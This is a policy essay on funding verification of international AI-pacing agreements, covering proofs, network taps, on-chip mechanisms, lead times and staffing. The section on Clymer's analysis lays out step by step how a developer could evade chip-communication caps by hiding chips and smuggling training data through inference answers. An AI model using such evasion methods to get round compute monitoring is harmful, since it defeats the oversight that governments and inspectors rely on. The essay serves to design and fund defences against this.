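There is a strong case for relying on companies for speed. A $500,000 grant would add less than half of one per cent to what investors put into those three proof companies alone, and nobody outside the industry could have organised the same scrutiny. But companies design their products to resist their own customers' adversaries, and a product becomes harder to change once many people use it. A funder who stayed out of these fields entirely would save money but have no say while the designs were still changing.

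The best small grants would adapt what companies have already built. One could fund running the training blueprint's public checker on the fastest Ethereum software, which Axiom publishes under a free licence, and measuring the cost. The work would take a few engineers and some graphics cards, and the result would replace an estimate that much of the case for training proofs depends on.

A second is a public scoreboard for AI proofs. Succinct credits Ethereum's scoreboard, Ethproofs, with starting fierce competition among suppliers, and Xia and colleagues want shared tests for AI with fixed models, text lengths and training steps. A treaty funder could add tests for secrecy and floating-point training. Unlike Ethereum, it could not promise winners a market worth billions, so it would probably have to offer prizes.

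Companies' own records offer a third opportunity. Anthropic plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, for its own security. If it gave an outsider a hash of these records every day, it could not change them later without detection. It could still record something false initially, but the hashes would cost almost nothing and would give inspectors a fixed set of records to compare with power readings and interviews.

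Finally, a funder could pay a team to attack commercial inference checks from the position of the company that runs them, with the company's signing keys and unlimited access to its servers. Anthropic and its competitors have little reason to test whether they could deceive their own customers.

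## How short AI timelines change the order of funding

Adapting commercial products for a treaty is worth funding only if the work finishes before governments need it. Several groups have estimated how long their preferred methods would take to develop, and leading AI companies have said when they expect AI to take over their research. If both sets of estimates are right, governments may start asking for verification when only the simplest methods are ready.

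### How long each method would take

| Method | Stated lead time | Whose figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews, chip registries | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart | Design and introduction |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | 1 to 2 years | Scher and Thiergart | Design and introduction |
| Power and network sensors | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart | Design and introduction |
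| Rerunning samples of declared training | 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart | Design and introduction |
| A data centre that both sides trust | 1 to 6 years | Scher and Thiergart | Design and introduction |
| Taps with a sealed room | Weeks or months | Cankaya | A target for deployment, not a forecast |
| Rules on data-centre computing in general | "Within a few years" | Harack and colleagues | Assumes serious effort |
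| Proofs of training | About 36 months | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | A deployable proof of concept |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart | Design, testing and fitting |
| New chips with verification built in | 2 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart | Until the new chips make up much of the stock |
| New chips with verification built in | 4 to 8 years | Petrie and Aarne | Until they displace older chips from frontier work |
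| New chips with verification built in | 6 to 10 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | From specification to installation across clusters |

These figures measure different things. Scher and Thiergart assumed political will like that after 9/11, and their "Medium" rating means that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop a mechanism's missing technology in a year. No programme of that size has begun, so hardly any of the development time they estimated in 2024 has elapsed.

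Cankaya's figure is a standard his design has to meet. Cankaya and colleagues likewise require their gateway to fit sites with 100,000 chips or more, which it does not yet do. Inspections are closer to ready, but Ansari notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot watch a site continuously. Ansari also describes a stronger version that adds hardware attestation, destructive tests on sampled chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed it said it was not yet feasible.

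Estimates of how long new chips will take vary most, partly because they use different endpoints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who favour proofs, compare the time to a proof of concept for their own method with the time until manufacturers have certified chips and installed them across whole clusters. The three-year programme that Ammann and Dalrymple propose for verification hardware would also end with a prototype. Chips and proofs may be about equally far from a first working version.

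The 36-month estimate also depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues single out three: faster repeatable arithmetic, a standard way to read the network traffic, and a proof of the backward pass, which is the riskiest. Counting from June 2026, their estimate would put a proof of concept in mid-2029 at the earliest, with treaty use later.

### When governments might ask

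In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the evidence behind the letter and reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to fully automate AI research by 2028. A simple model from METR, which extends recent trends, projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

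Neither date shows how fast AI would improve afterwards. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, for example if developers ran short of data. AI could also keep improving on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, without improving as much elsewhere.

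These forecasts are also about technology, and don't predict when governments will want an agreement. An accident worse than the attack on Hugging Face might make them want one well before 2028, or they might never want one. A funder therefore has to divide its money among several possible dates instead of planning only for the most likely one.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that inspections are ready by the end of 2027, taps by the end of 2028, proofs by the end of 2031 and on-chip mechanisms by the end of 2034. Suppose also that governments are equally likely to ask for verification at the end of 2027, 2029, 2032 or 2037. Inspections would be ready in all four cases, taps in three, proofs in two and on-chip mechanisms in one.

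Now suppose early dates are more likely, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Taps are ready for the last three dates, so their chance of being ready in time falls to 30 + 15 + 5 = 50%. The chance falls to 20% for proofs and 5% for on-chip mechanisms.

Inspections would rank first in both cases on readiness alone, but some methods are more useful than others once they work. In the next table, we assume that each method, if ready, adds a certain number of percentage points to the chance of catching a large violation. Multiplying that number by the method's chance of being ready gives its expected gain.

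| Method | Ready, equal dates | Ready, early dates likelier | Points added if ready | Expected gain, equal dates | Expected gain, early dates likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Taps | 75% | 50% | 30 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Proofs | 50% | 20% | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| On-chip mechanisms | 25% | 5% | 60 | 15 | 3 |

Taps now come first in both cases, and on-chip mechanisms move from second place to last when early dates become likelier.

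Cost can change the order again. Suppose preparing inspections costs $10 million, taps $20 million, proofs $10 million and on-chip mechanisms $60 million. If the dates are equally likely, taps give the most for the money, at about 11 points per $10 million, while inspections and proofs each give 10. If early dates are more likely, inspections lead with 10 and taps drop to 7.5. If chip makers paid $50 million of the on-chip cost to satisfy export controls, on-chip mechanisms would lead with 15 when the dates are equally likely, but would still be last, with 3, when early dates are more likely.

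A grant also deserves credit only for what would not have happened without it. Governments could send inspectors to count chips in 2027 even if no foundation had spent anything, so research money can improve inspections but isn't needed to make them possible. If a grant made taps ready in 2028 instead of 2030, it would make a difference if governments asked at the end of 2029, which has a 30% chance when early dates are more likely. A grant that brought on-chip mechanisms forward from 2036 to 2034 would make no difference at any of the four dates. Including more dates would make the contrast less stark, but saving two years would still be worth most when the tool would otherwise just miss the most likely date.

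### What governments could do with a year's notice

If the first request comes early, governments will have to use whatever they can install quickly. Joshua Clymer considers this case in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post written after about a week's research, and asks whether governments could slow training while letting companies keep serving users.

The simplest measures limit communication between chips, which training needs far more than inference does. Governments could unplug the fast cables between racks, or cap each rack at about 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text. Clymer thinks both would be possible with a year's notice. Scher and Thiergart calculated a similar cap of 125 kilobytes a second for groups of 128 chips. They estimated that ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B would send about 1.5 million times as much data in and out of each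 group as inference, then allowed for methods that might cut training traffic 10,000-fold. At the capped speed, loading the model would take about 75 days, so operators would need an occasional fast connection under supervision.

Clymer doubts that such caps would slow training much. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into producing the model's attempts at tasks, and that is inference. A cheating developer could proceed as follows:

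1. It hides 5% of its chips in secret data centres, where it calculates the updates to the model. Clymer notes that intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden weapons had a median error of 15%, so they might miss 5%.
2. It sends the updated model to its declared servers in pieces of about 3 gigabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second each piece takes about eight hours, a delay that Clymer thinks training could tolerate.
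3. The declared servers produce the attempts.
4. The developer sends the best attempts back, disguised as ordinary answers. Verifiers would rerun a sample, but current prototypes accept about 1% of mismatched output as normal.

The developer would lose little by sending back only 1% of the attempts, because the hidden chips could process at most about 5% of them. Scher and Thiergart noticed part of this problem in 2024, when they warned that communication limits might do little if generating data used most of the training compute.

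Clymer proposes three tougher measures, any one of which would probably make this kind of training impractical with today's algorithms:

- showing that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the servers' computing or memory
- wiping the servers' memory every few minutes
- reducing the data that a developer can hide in its answers to less than 0.01% of the traffic

Frequent wipes look the least practical. Cankaya estimated that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, too long to do it every few minutes. An hourly wipe would leave the servers idle for much of each hour and would still allow time to load a 360-megabyte model.

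Exact reruns are more promising, because the developer could no longer pass off hidden data as rounding errors. Cankaya has achieved them for a model with 4 billion weights. A small team could soon test whether the leak stays below 0.01% for a leading model with real hardware faults, and the result would show whether the quick approach works at all. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful, writing that it was feasible to develop these measures at short notice and that he expected prototypes of some of them within months.

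He guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that get around the tougher measures. Installing those measures might take about a year, so governments would have about two years in all to prepare something better, and he suggests security features on the chips. Two years falls within Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to three years for adding secure processors to existing chips. The estimates for new chips are all longer, so that work would have to start several years earlier.

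The year's grace also assumes that people are doing the research. If AI systems were rapidly inventing algorithms, Clymer writes, "all bets are off". These systems might split a model into thousands of tiny parts that developers could reload between wipes, or compress updates far more than anyone can now. Each rack could also train a small experimental model every few hours and send out only the results, so research could continue even if large training runs stopped. He sees no fundamental reason why communication limits would hold against this, although they might. Short timelines therefore make quick methods more valuable but also likely to fail sooner.

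### Crude checks and short pauses

A complete stop is much easier to verify than a partial one. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip without power cannot train anything. Inspectors or cameras could confirm that an operator had unplugged its AI chips or removed them from their racks. If a building held only AI equipment, meters on its main and backup power supplies could confirm that the whole building was shut down.

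The drawback is that users would lose their AI services too. IFP argues that a reliable agreement today would probably need intrusive measures of this kind, such as large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. It warns that without better technology, "pacing" could end up meaning a pause. Companies and governments might accept a pause for a few weeks after a disaster, but they are unlikely to accept one for years.

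Hidden chips also matter more as a pause gets longer. Suppose a state keeps 5% of its computing running in secret. To match a training run that used all its chips, it would need algorithms 20 times as efficient. At the estimated rate of a threefold improvement each year, that would take about 2.7 years:

log 20 / log 3 ≈ 2.7

Progress would probably be slower if most researchers had lost their computers, and faster if AI were doing the research. On these figures, a six-month pause could work with crude checks and an imperfect count of chips, while a three-year pause would need a much better search for hidden sites. That is a reason for inspectors to use a short pause to install taps and sensors while the machines are off.

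### Why slow work cannot wait

A funder who expects an early agreement may have reason to keep funding proofs and new chips, because an agreement may last for years and tools that arrive after it begins could still be useful. In the worked example, on-chip mechanisms are ready only 5% of the time when early dates are more likely, but that figure reflects only whether a tool exists on the day governments ask for it.

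Suppose instead that every agreement lasts ten years. If it starts at the end of 2027, on-chip mechanisms that arrive at the end of 2034 can serve for its last three years. If it starts at the end of 2029, they can serve for five years, and if it starts at the end of 2032, for eight. With early dates likelier, the average share of the agreement they cover is

(0.5 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.05 × 1) = 47%

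The same calculation gives 74% for proofs and 95% for taps. The order is the same, but on-chip mechanisms now look like a reasonable use of some of the money. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which also arrived late, is a precedent. The argument for funding on-chip mechanisms is weaker if the agreement is likely to collapse in its first year for lack of good evidence, because then only the early tools would help.

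Research that takes years also has to start before anyone is sure it will be needed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that states will have the option of an agreement only if the tools exist before negotiations begin. The United States began Project Vela, its programme for detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959 and launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963, about a week after that year's test-ban treaty took effect. IFP cites Vela as a model for an American research programme on AI verification. If work on new chips started only when governments asked for them, in 2029 for example, the chips would arrive between 2033 and 2037 even on the four-to-eight-year estimate.

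Scher and Thiergart list the work that they think has to begin early:

- FlexHEG devices
- data centres and computers that both sides trust
- records of existing chips
- records of the chip supply chain
- chips that can run models but not train them
- strong protection for model weights

Delay does more lasting harm to some items on this list than to others. A secure processor started late will arrive late, though a larger budget might recover some of the time. Starting late on chip records does permanent damage, because inspectors may never find chips sold without a record. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart urged governments to track the resale of H100 chips throughout 2025. Stolen model weights are equally hard to recover, so Scher and Thiergart describe strong security as possibly the only chance to monitor inference. Recording chips and securing weights are urgent whether AI advances quickly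 or slowly.

AI itself might shorten some lead times more than others. Researchers could use it to write and check proof software, search for flaws in a design or produce formal proofs that a circuit meets its specification. It would help much less with manufacturing, installing or certifying chips, or with watching a device for months to measure its error rate. Suppose that proofs need four years of design and programming and one year of installation, while chips need three years of design and five of manufacture, certification and installation. If AI made the design and programming five times faster from now on, proofs would take 1.8 years instead of five, and chips 5.6 years instead of eight. In the worked example where early dates are more likely, the chance of being ready in time would rise from 20% to 50% for proofs and from 5% to 20% for chips.

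Short timelines affect what to fund first as well as which method to favour. If AI will soon write much of the software cheaply, a funder can leave some of the programming until later and pay now for things that take time in the physical world, such as a test site, tamper-evident enclosures and long trials of taps on working servers. Those trials would also produce the error rates that designers of proof systems and secure processors will need, and more computing can't shorten a year of measurements.

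## Whether money, people or political demand is the limit

A test site for verification equipment needs money to build it, engineers to run it and, eventually, a government that wants the results. Researchers disagree about which of these is scarcest. The answer matters to funders because a salary budget is useless if nobody suitable applies, and a finished device may go unused if no government asks for it.

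### Money

In the most specific estimate of spending, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton (2026) estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements, and perhaps only £5 million to £10 million. At $1.30 to the pound, £15 million is about $20 million, or a fifth of the $100 million that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assumed it cost to train a single 2024 model. Milton discloses that he runs Amodo, which would benefit from more spending. His figure leaves out what investors have put into proofs and confidential computing for ordinary customers.

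Most of the programmes open to newcomers are small or have no published total. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists several. The workshop's organisers offered quick research grants, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving ran an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. IFP promised $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help finding money and a team. On Manifund, where donors fund individual projects, a co-author of the training blueprint asked for about $8,000 a month to work in Paris on cheaper proofs, and a donor approved the grant.

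| Programme | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AViD research grants | Applications closed 8 June 2026 | No total given |
| Coefficient Giving's incubator | Applications closed 16 June 2026 | No total given |
| IFP's call for proposals | Open in May 2026 | $10,000 per winning proposal |
| Paris project on Manifund | 2026 | About $32,000 to $96,000, for 4 to 12 months |
| UK verification project | Suggested by Milton, August 2026 | £10 million |
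| Ammann and Dalrymple's hardware programme | Proposal | About $30 million over three years |

The two largest figures are proposals that nobody has yet funded.

A shortage of money hurts some methods much more than others. The Paris project needs little more than a salary and office space. A team that builds taps or power sensors needs AI hardware to test them on. IFP reports that one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack over $3 million, and that an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. One such cluster could cost more than the whole field has spent so far.

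### People

Milton estimates that about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on verification, in fewer than a dozen projects. Fewer than three of those projects have more than five full-time staff. IFP estimates that the field has barely 50 people, and calls even that optimistic. IFP's count is probably higher because it is not limited to full-time engineers. Petrie and Aarne estimated that building the parts of a FlexHEG would take 40 to 90 person-years, so Milton's 15 engineers would need three to six years if they did nothing else.

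Many more people have relevant skills. Over 100 researchers and engineers attended the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026, which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside a major academic conference on computer security. They discussed confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, sensors and formal verification. If Milton's count is roughly right, most of the attendees have other jobs. Persuading some of them to switch would be quicker than training new engineers.

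About 40 people attended a smaller workshop in Berkeley, which the Future of Life Institute initiated. They thought the field was tiny and short of both talent and funding. The two shortages are hard to separate, because a field with little money has few posts and so attracts few people.

Some signs suggest that people are scarcer than money. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were all hiring when the AViD report came out, so they had some money for salaries. An incubator also makes most sense for a funder with more money than organisations to give it to. Neither fact proves a shortage of people, since the report does not say how long the posts stayed open or how many people applied.

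The hardest people to find are probably those who combine skills from different fields. A tap designer has to program network hardware that handles 100 gigabits a second and also understand how AI chips exchange data. Testing the finished device by attacking it takes a different kind of expert. Milton argues that serious testing needs people with experience of state-level hacking and defence, such as the staff of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A charity can't easily hire such people, but a government could lend them.

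A large grant would quickly run into the shortage of people. If the UK funded Milton's £10 million project and spent about £2.3 million of it on one rack of AI servers, the rest would pay for about 17 engineers for three years, assuming each costs £150,000 a year including overheads. By Milton's count, that is more people than now work full-time in the whole field.

### Political demand

AI industry staff have made the clearest request for verification. In their open letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", they said that the world lacks both the technical and governance tools to pace AI progress deliberately across the industry. According to the AViD report, OpenAI has also said that a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures" could give researchers time to solve safety problems.

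Governments have gone less far. The White House calls its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the warning channel agreed in September. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

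Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described, so inspectors would have no text to check compliance against.

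The White House has also made clear that it does not want to slow AI. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology, and Bessent called America's lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

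Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

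Some demand may come from rules inside the United States. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed September's White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors will monitor the safety of models, not how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He thinks almost every plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, depends on such checks. If the accord's auditors also checked these reports, verification teams would have customers before any treaty existed.

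### Which claims to verify

Weak demand also leaves engineers unsure what to build, so Amodo has asked companies and governments which claims matter most. Its examples include claims about inference and tested models, and a claim that training follows agreed code and data.

A verification tool could be useless if governments choose to limit something it doesn't detect. Suppose engineers perfect a way to show that a cluster does no training, and governments then decide to limit automated AI research. AI agents that write code and design experiments use inference, so a developer could pass the check while its agents did forbidden research. IFP wants "pacing" to target particular research activities and to move computing towards customers or safety work. Lifland's reports would sort computing in a similar way. Both would require a verifier to know the purpose of the computing as well as the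 amount.

Research on how to turn general goals into claims that someone can check needs few engineers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western authors, examine this question in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. IFP would make defining such goals one of the main tasks of a new consortium led jointly by the US government's AI standards centre and industry. It thinks the government has to take part because officials know which claims an international agreement would need.

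### Can political will replace technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue that access can stand in for missing technology. This suggests that political demand matters most, because states that wanted an agreement badly enough could grant the access. IFP adds that intelligence agencies would probably have to do much of the checking under an early agreement.

But this argument also gives a reason to fund technology when political will is weak. A government would be much more willing to let a rival read a power meter than to let the rival's inspectors walk through a laboratory. Better equipment could therefore make an agreement possible with less political will, provided that governments want one at all.

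### What each diagnosis would fund

If money is the limit, a funder should pay for engineering that companies neglect, starting with hardware that several teams can share. IFP proposes test clusters that government, industry and non-profit teams could all use. AI companies would lend some of the machines, which would help as much as a grant.

If people are the limit, the money should go toward moving people into this work. At the Paris project's rate of $8,000 a month, $1 million would pay for about ten researchers for a year. Industrial engineers would cost more. The UK's AI Security Institute persuaded staff from American AI companies to spend time working in government. A funder could similarly pay universities and security firms to release experts for a year, with a promise that they could return to their old jobs.

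Prizes could also attract outsiders. IFP suggests simple prizes for problems with clear goals, such as identifying a computing task from its power readings or speeding up proofs. These would suit people who already have computers and a salary, but would do little for a skilled engineer who has to give up a job to take part.

If demand is the limit, a funder should support diplomacy and demonstrations that officials can watch. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites between 1988 and 1990 to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. Milton suggests using British data centres in the same way. He also suggests that the AI Security Institute review Amodo's pilot and try to disguise training as inference. The government would not need to fund an outside group for this.

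IFP's most ambitious proposal is a contest between teams that each run a small cluster. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then compete for prizes by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This would be expensive, but it would train engineers, test equipment and give officials a demonstration to watch, so it would be useful whichever shortage is worst.

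### How demand and supply feed each other

Some people in the industry think governments would be more interested in limits if they could enforce them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the World Economic Forum that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" in which rivals slow down together. If difficulty with enforcement is holding governments back, building verification tools would itself create political demand for limits.

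Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments will ask for verification in the next few years and a 30% chance that a good tool will be ready. The chance of both is 3%. Doubling either probability raises that to 6%, so a funder should choose whichever is cheaper to double.

Suppose instead that having a tool encourages governments to ask for it, so that the chance of a request is 10% plus a tenth of the chance that a tool is ready. The chance of having both a request and a ready tool then starts at 13% × 30% = 3.9%. If engineering doubled the chance that a tool is ready, this would rise to 16% × 60% = 9.6%. If diplomacy doubled the original 10%, it would rise to 23% × 30% = 6.9%. In this example, the effect of tools on requests makes engineering the better investment.

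There is some historical evidence for both sides. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Milton considers this Joint Verification Experiment key to the adoption of nuclear verification technology. In 1990, a treaty the two countries had signed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests came into force. But Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy on inspections before the experiment. The Trilateral Initiative had working equipment by 2002, but neither Russia nor the United States used it under an agreement.

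Better verification tools probably do little to raise political demand for an agreement in Washington at the moment, because Trump's stated objection is to controlling AI at all. The tools might matter more to officials who already worry about AI but fear that China would cheat, and to whoever is in office after an AI accident.

### Telling the diagnoses apart

A funder does not have to settle this by argument, because each shortage should leave different traces.

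| Observation | Likely limit | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts stay vacant for six months | People | The salary is too low |
| Funders turn down projects that they rate highly | Money | Reviewers rate too generously |
| Teams have staff and designs but no chips to test them on | Money | A company could lend the chips |
| A tool survives determined attacks, but nobody will try it, even for free | Demand | It checks the wrong claim |
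| A government publishes the claims it wants checked, and no team offers to build the tool | People or money | The claims are too hard to check |

Funders and employers already have much of the evidence. The AViD organisers could publish how many applications they received, how many they thought worth funding and how many they funded. Amodo, Lucid and RAND could report how long their vacancies lasted. An employer could also readvertise an unfilled post at a much higher salary, and if good candidates then applied, that would show that money was the limit.

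Demand is harder to measure because governments may keep their interest secret. The accord's auditors could show by early 2027 whether companies will let outsiders check how they use their computing power. Milton wants verification to be a central topic at a 2027 AI summit in Geneva. If officials there named even one claim they wanted to check, engineers would know what to build.
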